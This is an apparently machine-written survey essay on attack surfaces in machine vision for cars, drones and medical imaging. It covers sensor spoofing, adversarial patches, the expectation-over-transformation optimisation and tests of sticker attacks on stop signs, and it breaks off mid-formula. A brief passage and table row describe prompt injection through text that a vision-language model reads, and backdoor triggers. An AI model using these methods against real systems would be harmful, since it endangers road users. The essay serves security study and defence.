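# Attack Surfaces Created by Machine Vision and Automated Decision-Making in Safety-Critical Systems

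## Attack surfaces and how machines perceive and steer

Machine vision uses cameras or other imaging sensors, together with software, to work out what an image contains or what surrounds a machine. In a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure or kill people, the result helps determine what the system does. For example, an automated car brakes for a pedestrian, a drone steers round a mast, or a hospital program marks a shadow on a scan for a radiologist. These systems rely largely on learned perception, which is software that engineers train on examples rather than write as rules. Anyone who can alter a system's inputs or training data may be able to change what it does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists well-known cases, including altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the opposite lane and stop signs that a model mistook for speed limit signs.

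### Attack surface, entry point and trust boundary

The term "attack surface" comes from computer security. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally to compare versions of Windows, and *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, turned it into a more general measure. They counted opportunities for attack, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, and argued that a count of known bugs leaves out undiscovered ones that an attacker may use. Their surface has three dimensions: the processes and data that an attacker wants to control or needs along the way, the channels and protocols that lead to them, and the access rights that limit who may do what. More targets, more channels or broader access rights make the surface larger.

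Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, defined entry points as the methods in a system's code that receive data from its environment. The data may come directly from a user or another program, or indirectly from a file that an attacker wrote earlier. They also weighted each part of the surface by the damage an attacker could do with it relative to the effort needed. In their account, a large surface means that an attacker can probably exploit existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more harm, but it does not imply that the system has many vulnerabilities.

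*Attack Surface Definitions*, by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, reviews the literature and finds that professionals understand the phrase "attack surface" in different ways. NIST's glossary defines it broadly as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This definition suits a machine with cameras, because an outsider can influence a car's decisions through a stop sign even though the sign is not part of the car's code. In this wider sense, an entry point is any single place an attacker can use, such as a road sign, a lens, a network message or a model file, and the attack surface is all of them together. A sticker on a wall that a camera films an hour later works much like Manadhata and Wing's file, which an attacker writes and the system later reads, except that a public street has no access rights.

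A trust boundary is the line past which a system treats the data it has received as reliable. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed trustworthy on the other. Validation code lets data cross that line safely. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the border between the public internet and a private network as one example, and warns that designers may need to validate or block whatever crosses it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* traces the term to the 2003 edition of the textbook *Writing Secure Code*, since the 2002 edition lacks it. An engineer can usually point to the code that checks a web server's input, but in a car's vision system the boundary lies somewhere between the lens and the list of detected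 objects. Checking an image's format or length cannot show whether the image is deceptive.

### The sensors

Cars carry several kinds of sensor because each has its own weaknesses. A camera is a passive sensor whose lens focuses ambient light on a chip, which records the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Cameras are cheap and their images are rich in detail, but the images contain no distances, so software has to infer them from learned cues or a second lens. Cameras also perform poorly in low light.

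LiDAR measures distance directly. The sensor emits short infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. Since each pulse travels out and back, the distance is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the delay. An echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away returns after about 267 nanoseconds, and a timing error of ten nanoseconds would move the measured point by a metre and a half. Pulses in many directions give a point cloud, a set of 3D coordinates. As Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, point out, a sensor that works by waiting for returning light is open to spoofing, in which an attacker sends it a false signal that it takes for a real one. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research. Theirs covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception.)

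Automotive radar transmits a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency changes steadily, and mixes it with the reflection. The difference in their frequencies gives an object's distance, and the change in the mixed signal from one chirp to the next gives its speed towards or away from the sensor. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but it resolves shapes and angles more coarsely than a camera or LiDAR.

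The vehicle uses two further instruments to locate itself. A satellite receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites in known positions. GNSS is the general name for such satellite systems, and GPS is the American one. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. Software can add up its readings to track the vehicle's movement without an outside signal, but small errors accumulate until another source corrects them.

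### One pedestrian, from light to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. The car would cover that distance in just under three seconds. Khan and colleagues divide the driving task into perception, planning and control, and note that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct.

The camera converts light from the pedestrian's coat into numbers, and the LiDAR does the same with a laser echo. The design already assumes that the light came from the scene through a clean lens and that the echo came from the sensor's own pulse.

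Next, a widely used neural network for object detection, such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, takes the image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("person") and a confidence score. A different network produces 3D boxes from the point cloud. Both networks process the raw readings as if they were an accurate record of the street.

Sensor fusion then combines the results into one estimate of the surroundings. In early fusion, software projects the laser points onto the image and extracts features from the combined data. This method depends on exact calibration between the sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software then pairs the bounding boxes the detectors produce. It counts a LiDAR box and a camera box as the same object when their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a set threshold. Late fusion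 depends on the detectors not failing at the same time, and Khan and colleagues consider it vulnerable to an attacker who deceives several sensors independently.

Tracking links detections across frames, so that a series of boxes becomes one pedestrian with a position and a velocity. It relies on the boxes consistently being roughly where the pedestrian is. Prediction extends the track to estimate whether the pedestrian will be in the lane in two seconds, so any error in the tracked speed or direction carries over into the estimate.

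The planner also needs the car's own position. Localization software supplies it, often to within centimetres, by combining satellite and inertial readings and matching them with a detailed map. The planner uses all this information to choose a path and a speed, and it relies on the list of objects being complete. If no earlier stage reported a pedestrian, the planner treats that stretch of road as free. The control software assumes the plan is safe and converts it into steering, acceleration and braking commands. The brake unit applies pressure when it receives a command over the car's internal network, and it depends on that command having come from the controller.

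### Drivers, single models and other machines

How much a perception error matters depends partly on whether a human is supervising. The SAE J3016 standard sorts vehicles into levels from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation in all conditions. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) gives lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, as a widespread example. An attentive driver acts as a second perception system, which a sticker on the road is unlikely to fool. In driverless operation at Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the vehicle has to supervise, so the machine must check for errors itself.

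Some developers use end-to-end driving, in which a single model replaces most of the chain and turns sensor readings into a path or a steering command. The external attack surface stays much the same, since the cameras still face the same street, but engineers lose the intermediate lists and tracks where they could compare one result with another. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a second survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, excludes these designs, so its findings apply to the modular chain.

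Zhang and colleagues show that drones share that chain, but with a different emphasis. A drone must constantly correct its balance, so its lowest-level controllers depend heavily on the IMU and run very fast, at 400 cycles per second in the autopilot software PX4. Drones generally take their position from satellites and plan around obstacles as they appear, whereas cars need lane-level precision and must predict what other road users will do. In diagnostic imaging, a scanner takes the place of the camera, and a hospital network carries the picture to a model, which reports a finding. The last link is usually a clinician who decides on treatment, rather than a mechanical part like the car's brake.

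### Inputs that make a model wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a learned model gives a wrong answer. Let x be an image, y the correct answer and f the model, with f(x) = y. Let A(x) be the set of altered images that the attacker may produce from x without changing the correct answer. An adversarial example is then any image x′ for which

x′ ∈ A(x) and f(x′) ≠ y.

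If the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, the attack is targeted. Everything else depends on the choice of A(x).

Much of the literature allows small changes anywhere in the image, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any pixel value. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the problem in these terms. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the vulnerability to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and every value shifts by ε in the unfavourable direction, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Because an image has so many pixels, this total can be large even when each shift is invisible.

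Physical attacks more often involve a local change. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which proposes a defence for object detectors, marks one restricted region with a mask m, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The attacker can fill the region with any pattern p:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A printed or displayed pattern that has this effect on a camera image is a patch. It need not touch the object it affects, since earlier attacks on detectors had succeeded with patches far from it.

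Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that definitions based on small changes no longer reflected any real security concern. They prefer to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, and they ask researchers to state what the attacker can do. Sometimes the input only has to look unsuspicious to a bystander, and sometimes it has no constraints. NIST reports a case that supports this broader definition. Among 4,600 images that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring, without optimizing against the model. An adversarial patch on a street does not need to be invisible either, but unlike a digital perturbation, it has to work despite changes in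 distance, angle and lighting.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers test

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes will do the most damage. NIST treats this as a worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, but few outsiders could run even that many chosen images through the detector inside a car. A transfer attack is probably more practical for them. They design the attack on a substitute model, then use it on a target model they have not examined. This can succeed because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but success is not guaranteed.

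A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected (LiDAR researchers call this a removal attack), and an appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built both against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN and reported success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. A successful hiding attack might make a car miss a pedestrian, and an appearing attack might make it brake hard on an empty road.

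Those rates describe the output of a detector, which is only one stage of the chain. On recorded frames, the next image is the same whatever the software decides. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the system's actions change what its sensors pick up next, so a steering error can correct itself or get worse. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences for the AI components of automated driving, found that 90.5% of 63 works evaluated the component and only 25.4% ran any test of the whole system with closed-loop control. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that a disturbance from a sensor attack matters only if it survives fusion and the later modules and changes how the vehicle moves. In 2026, Khan and colleagues still listed limited real-world testing among the field's gaps.

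### Where an outsider can get in

Gupta and Passerone sort the attack surface of vehicle vision into data, model and input. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, such as training data, the model, source code or the inputs during use. It would group a sticker with a laser because both change the input, but the table separates them because they require very different access. Written instructions also have their own row, because a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, may follow words in its input as commands. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Some attacks need two entry points. A backdoor, for instance, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

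| Entry point | What an attacker puts in | Access the attacker needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Objects, patches, markings or projected images | A place within the sensor's view; no contact with the vehicle | During operation |
| The sensor | Light, laser pulses, radio signals or sound; a film on the lens | Proximity or a line of sight, with suitable equipment; brief physical contact for the lens | During operation |
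| The data path | False frames, messages or code between sensor, computer and actuators | A connection to the internal network, a compromised component or a remotely exploitable flaw | During operation, sometimes after earlier preparation |
| The training data and model file | Altered examples, labels or model parameters | A way to contribute to or change the dataset, or a position in the supply chain for models and updates | Before deployment or at an update; a backdoor also needs its trigger during operation |
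| Written instructions | Text that a vision-language model treats as a command | A place in the camera's view, or a way to deliver a message or document that the model reads | During operation |

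## Why a camera image cannot be validated like a command

Programmers protect software from bad input by deciding in advance which inputs are legal and rejecting the rest. MITRE's *CWE-20*, the catalogue entry for software that omits this step or gets it wrong, lists properties to check, such as the data's length, type and syntax, its consistency with related fields, and a signature that proves its source. A colour field in a form, for example, should reject "boat", even though the word contains only permitted letters. MITRE recommends accepting only inputs that strictly fit the specification, since a list of forbidden inputs will probably miss at least one.

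This method works well for a brake command. The command might consist of a number from 0 to 100 for the braking force and a counter that rises by one with each message, so an engineer could describe every valid command in a few lines. It is much harder to describe every valid picture of a road.

### Valid input as a formal language

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, turns input validation into a general principle. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar defines exactly. The code that handles input should then work as a recognizer for that language. If L is the set of valid inputs and R the recognizer, then for every string w

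R(w) = accept ⟺ w ∈ L.

The recognizer must be sound, accepting nothing outside L, and complete, accepting everything in L. It must also reach an answer on every string. Sassaman and colleagues trace much of today's computer insecurity to programs that don't meet these requirements. An attacker looks for a string that the programmer never expected but the code accepts, and uses it to make the program do something unintended.

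Some input languages are so expressive that no recognizer can meet the condition. Whether a string is valid is then undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every string, however much testing the developers do. Designers should therefore keep input languages simple. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by the same group, discusses the database query language SQL. Programmers often try to filter out malicious SQL with patterns that are too weak to follow its nested structure. The paper recommends defining the small subset of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for that subset. It says that a provably correct parser greatly reduces the reachable attack surface but does not make a system unexploitable.

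Two components can also interpret the same input differently. Momot, Bratus and colleagues call this a parser differential in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*. For example, when a certificate used to prove a website's identity contained several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer also accepted two banks' names further along, and Firefox accepted any name at all.

### What a grammar of road images would need

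Each frame from a 1920 by 1080 colour camera contains about 6.2 million values between 0 and 255, always in the same order. Fixed-length formats like this belong to the simplest class of formal language, so a short program can check them perfectly. However, that program accepts every array of the right size, whether it shows an empty road, a road with a forged sign or random noise. The number of such arrays has nearly 15 million digits.

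A stricter check would need a narrower L that contains only images showing the road as it is. No such set exists, because the same pixels may be accurate on one street and inaccurate on another. The check would have to compare the image with the street itself, but the car has a camera because it has no other complete source of information about the street.

The objects in an image are also hard to define. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined this assumption by trying to write rules for "pedestrian". An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very likely a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair. A pedestrian is almost certainly less than eight feet tall,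 but this rule doesn't exclude a postbox. The rules also depend on "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

A more precise definition of "pedestrian" helps only a little. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "person going on foot", which excludes wheelchair users, and notes that incomplete specifications are not unique to machine learning. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. People who label training images could probably apply that definition consistently, but a program would still need some way to recognize a person.

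In practice, engineers specify the concept by example. They tell the system what a pedestrian is by supplying pictures of pedestrians in a training set, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases, while a training set is finite and may not represent the rest. They calculated that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would still apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one. Practitioners interviewed by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) also reported difficulty in specifying edge cases, data and annotations. *Runtime Monitoring of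 Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes formal specification over learned representations as an open challenge.

### Origin, integrity, freshness and truth

Whether an image is valid depends on several questions that need different checks. For example, a computer may receive a frame, treat it as coming from the car's front camera, and draw a conclusion from it.

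- Origin: the front camera created the frame.
- Integrity: the frame is bit for bit what its creator sent, whoever the creator was.
- Freshness: the time between the frame's creation and its arrival is below a limit that the designer has set.
- Truth: the conclusion holds for the surroundings at the moment the system acts on it.

Origin and integrity are easy to confuse. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) warns against loosely using the term "data authentication" for checksums, since a checksum may protect integrity without showing who sent the data. Engineers use the cyclic redundancy check, a common checksum, to catch accidental changes, but someone who fabricates a frame can calculate a correct checksum for it.

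Unlike the other properties, truth belongs to the conclusion drawn from the data, not to the data itself. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty* divides perception into a sensory step, which produces data, and an interpreting step, which turns the data into a description of the world. The interpreting step can produce a false description even when the sensory step has perfectly recorded the light that reached the lens.

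The table applies the definitions to seven cases. In most of them, the software detects a stop sign and concludes that the sign governs the car's lane at that spot. In the cases of the erased sign and the leaves, the software detects no sign and concludes that none applies.

| Case | Origin | Integrity | Freshness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's camera films a forged stop sign | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: no road authority put it there |
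| The camera films a real stop sign on the back of a lorry | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: the sign is cargo |
| The camera films a stop sign printed on a shirt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: it is only a picture of a sign |
| An attacker replays a genuine frame a minute late | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail if the car has moved on; pass if nothing has changed |
| An attacker sends a fabricated frame that happens to match the scene | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
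| An attacker erases a sign from a genuine frame on its way to the computer | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Leaves hide a real sign, and nobody attacks | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Cryptographic authentication of the data link, with a counter or a time stamp, can detect the replayed, fabricated and altered frames. It cannot detect the forged sign, the lorry, the shirt or the leaves, because in those cases the camera and the link work as they should.

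The fabricated frame accurately shows the scene, but the computer should still reject it because its sender may choose to show something false in the next frame. The replayed frame might also be harmless if the car has been waiting at a junction. But a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 800 metres in a minute, so the sign in a minute-old frame is far behind it.

Rules about context could catch some of the false conclusions. For example, a system could ignore a stop sign that moves with the traffic, such as one on a lorry. Salay and Czarnecki propose a similar rule that a figure in a shop window does not count as a pedestrian, because it may be a mannequin. But a forged sign on an ordinary post at an ordinary junction would satisfy any such rule. A map might show that no sign belongs there, but it might also lack a genuine temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning.

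### The argument and its objections

These points fit together into an argument about machine vision in general:

1. Whoever can write to a channel that a machine acts on can influence the machine.
2. Learned perception makes the appearance of the surroundings such a channel.
3. People nearby can write to this channel without network access.
4. No complete specification of valid images exists.

The conclusion is that machine vision enlarges the attack surface, and that rejecting malformed input cannot close the part it adds.

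**Forged signs can deceive human drivers too.** Sassaman and colleagues use a model of communication that supports the premise about channels. A source encodes a message M as a signal E(M), and the receiver decodes it as D(E(M)). An attacker who can alter the message before encoding, or the signal in transit, can make the receiver do something the source did not intend. For example, a road authority encodes "stop" as a red octagon, which an outsider can tamper with. A human driver will probably also stop at a convincing forged stop sign, so forged signs alone show only that cars with machine vision share an old weakness of road traffic.

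Adversarial examples make the machine's case different. With a suitable sticker on a stop sign, a person still reads "stop" while the model classifies the sign as something else. This resembles a parser differential, with the human and the model as the two parsers. Other road users tend to notice a sign that misleads them and can report it, but they have no reason to report one that only looks scruffy. Cars with the same model are also likely to share a mistake, whereas human drivers vary.

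Earlier automation also relied on sensors. Anti-lock brakes act on wheel-speed readings, and navigation systems act on satellite signals that an attacker can imitate, so machines could be attacked through their physical inputs before learned perception was introduced. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) consider industry practice against older attacks, such as GPS spoofing and false messages on a car's internal network, relatively mature. But they argue that vision-centred designs bring a new class of vulnerabilities, because a vision model's output feeds into planning and control with little human oversight.

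A camera also gives an attacker more freedom than a simpler sensor does. A wheel-speed sensor supplies one number, which software can compare with a physical maximum and with the other three wheels. A camera supplies millions of numbers per frame, and almost any combination of them could occur. The software then applies a learned function whose response to unusual combinations nobody has fully described. A camera image therefore cannot be validated like a command, in the sense that outsiders can control much of its content and a range check can exclude little of it.

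Attacking a vehicle through what its camera sees usually requires physical presence. Someone using a sticker has to put it up at the roadside, where witnesses and cameras may record the act, and it reaches only the cars that pass it. This makes a simultaneous attack on thousands of vehicles much harder than it would be through a network, where someone who breaks into a manufacturer's update server might reach a whole fleet from another country.

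An attacker has to place a sign or patch in person, but it keeps working after they leave and affects every susceptible car that passes. The risk of being caught also depends on somebody recognizing the object as an attack, which is less likely if it looks like graffiti or advertising. The need for physical access therefore reduces the expected scale of attacks but does not remove the entry point. It hinders attackers who want mass disruption more than someone who wants to affect one junction or one person's usual route.

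**Physics and limits on action can stand in for a specification.** This objection is the most constructive because it gives engineers something to build. They may not need to define every valid image if they can state what must hold in all of them. Salay and Czarnecki call such a statement a partial specification. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may allow several but still rules some out. For example, a partial specification might require the system to keep classifying a pedestrian as a pedestrian when the image shifts by one pixel.

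*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) develops a logic for requirements of this kind. It refers to the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated Uber vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian, but its software kept changing its classification of her and so could not predict her path. A requirement that an object keep a consistent class would have exposed that fault without a definition of "pedestrian". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys methods that keep a perception system's output consistent with logical constraints.

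Salay and Czarnecki also describe two ways to contain the learned component. In a safety envelope, ordinary code enforces a simpler requirement, and the learned model works within the limits set by that code. For obstacle avoidance, it may be enough to separate objects from empty space, which they think engineers might be able to specify completely. In a Simplex architecture, a cautious fallback takes over when the model's confidence is low, for instance by treating everything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian.

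Such measures can prevent much harm, but they do not change the premise about specification. An attacker can look for a wrong answer that the partial specification allows. For example, a patch that produces the same wrong class in every frame passes a consistency check. The Simplex fallback depends on low confidence, but an adversarial example may produce a confident mistake. Caution can also help an attacker, because a car that treats every small object as a pedestrian is easier to stop with a cardboard box. Physical checks can establish that a metal octagon stands 30 metres ahead, but not that it is an authorised sign installed by the council.

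The argument shows that format checks cannot provide a complete defence, but not how far consistency checks and limits on action can reduce the harm.

### A wider surface and a less safe system

A larger attack surface does not by itself make a system more dangerous. Part of the reason is that some weaknesses have no corresponding threat and therefore imply no risk. Shirey's glossary calls such a weakness a "dangling vulnerability".

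Safety, which ISO 26262 defines as the absence of unreasonable risk, also covers harm that involves no attacker. A camera-based emergency brake gives outsiders a new way to make a car stop, but it also stops the car for pedestrians the driver has not seen. Counting entry points is not enough to determine whether the car is safer overall, because that depends on how many collisions the brake prevents and how many attackers cause by triggering it.

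A system with fewer entry points can be easier to attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite Tesla's driver-assistance systems as the best example of a move to vision alone, without LiDAR or radar. Leaving out a sensor removes an entry point, but it also removes a reading that the software could have compared with the camera's, which may make it easier for a hiding attack to succeed.

A model that misses partly covered signs can fail when leaves grow over a sign or when someone covers it on purpose, so accident risk and attack risk need to be assessed together. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) propose a workflow that combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the corresponding standard for vehicle cybersecurity. They apply both analyses to the same neural network weaknesses,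 such as poor generalization and lack of robustness.

The two risks still need different estimates. Leaves grow independently of traffic, so records of past journeys can indicate how often they hide a sign. An attacker can choose the junction and the hour, so those records are little help in predicting how often an attacker will hide one.

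## Objects, markings and projections placed in the scene

A sticker meant to make a vision system misread a road sign has to work while the camera is moving. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the image from a few pixels across to a hundred or more, the viewing angle changes, and sun or shadow shifts the colours. The attack's success depends largely on how effective the printed pattern remains under these changes.

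### Patterns that failed at a distance

In one of the earliest printed attacks, in 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. A classifier still mislabelled the photos, but they held the phone close to the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, asked whether such patterns would affect a moving car. They took 180 photos of stop signs from a car, altered 130 of them with three standard white-box methods, printed the results on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were small, so these distances correspond to viewing a real sign from several metres away.

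One method builds up the alteration in many small steps. At half a metre, the YOLO detector found signs altered this way only 45% as often as clean prints. At 1.5 metres it found them 96% as often, probably because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern's fine detail. A coarser pattern, which the group had designed against a classifier, worked better from further away. Each pattern seemed to work best at a particular distance, so a car driving past would misread the sign briefly and read it correctly in most frames. The detector found only 65% of clean prints at the shorter distance and 28% at the longer, which makes the comparison at 1.5 metres weak.

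Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. They wrote that if no one could, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found such a construction. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), generates many random views of the pattern and optimises the average result over all of them. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

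E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here x is the original image, and t is a random transformation, such as rotation, resizing, dimmer light or camera noise. The attacker draws t from the distribution T. The term t(x′) is what the camera would capture from one view, and E is the average over all views.

The first term measures the attack's success. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to y*, the wrong class the attacker wants. Its logarithm falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so a pattern scores badly if it fails completely from even a few viewpoints.

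The second term penalises visible differences from the original. It compares the two images after the transformation, as an observer would see them, using LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, makes the pattern less noticeable but more likely to fail.

The software cannot average over every possible view, so it samples new views at each step, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and adjusts the pattern accordingly. The transformations that produce these views must be differentiable. For a flat print, they take the form t(x) = Ax + b. For a solid object, x is the texture on its surface and t renders the object in a random pose. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the same calculation applies.

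A patch is a special case in which the attacker may change only the pixels inside a mask. The random transformations also vary the patch's position and size, and the attacker can drop the penalty if the patch doesn't need to resemble anything. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker replaces the first term with one that rewards low confidence in the real object.

Athalye's group tested EOT on Inception v3, a standard image classifier, with full knowledge of the model. Across 1,000 altered flat images, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class in 96.4% of random simulated views. The group then 3D-printed a turtle with a texture designed to make the model classify it as a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photos, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was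 labeled that way in 59 of 100 photos.

The attacker has to guess T, the distribution of transformations the object will undergo, in advance. For the printed objects, T included errors in the printer's colours as well as lighting and camera noise. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, so more robust objects tend to be easier to notice.

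### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

The best-known physical attack from this period used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported that the target model assigned the attacker's chosen class in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The target was a classifier, which only labels the type of sign it is shown, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a full street scene.

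*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* appeared as a reply in October 2017. The sticker team had shared its data and commented on the manuscript. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the exchange and treats it as evidence that digital results often do not carry over to physical objects.

In December 2017, three of the four people who had written in July that there was currently no need to worry published a construction that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) also reports physical objects that worked, although the method needed large, visible changes. The paper calls the result surprising because a detector searches for its own bounding box and cannot place it very accurately, which ought to disrupt a carefully aligned pattern.

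These experiments showed that a printed pattern could fool a detector, but they all used research models. For years, almost nobody tested the patterns on cars that people could buy.

### Thirty tests on commercial cars

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say exactly which cars they tested, so the paper names five models that include the four. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one does both), which gave the team five functions to attack.

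They chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2, from the sticker team, and the attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the original target models.

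The manufacturers do not publish their software, so the team designed each attack separately on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They did this for both a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Three attacks, two substitute models and five functions make 30 combinations, and the team tested each one three times on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

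Every car detected the clean signs every time. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The two exceptions were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack designed on YOLO v5, which both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

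| Function | Combinations that hid the sign | Did the car still remember a sign after it had been out of sight for 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Despite the low average, one product had a serious weakness. The RP2 pattern worked on Car 2 every time, although the original paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Car 2's maker may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms, or may still use an older model, but they could not inspect the system to check. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car even though its paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, so a result on one car is evidently a poor guide to results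 on others.

The two averages also measure different things. The original papers mostly counted frames in which a model missed the sign, while Wang's team counted whole approaches in which the car never displayed it. Three runs is also a small sample, since a pattern that works 70% of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding three times in a row. The team's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023 looks generous, because it counts all sales of five brands based on one model from each of four brands.

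### Cars that remember signs

While investigating why the attacks failed, the team found a design feature they call "spatial memorization". They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

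Remembering a detected sign makes sense for a driver, who needs to know about a stop sign even if a lorry blocks it for a moment. But because a single detection puts the sign in memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an appearing attack needs to work only once.

Suppose the approach contains n separate moments at which the car could detect and remember a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

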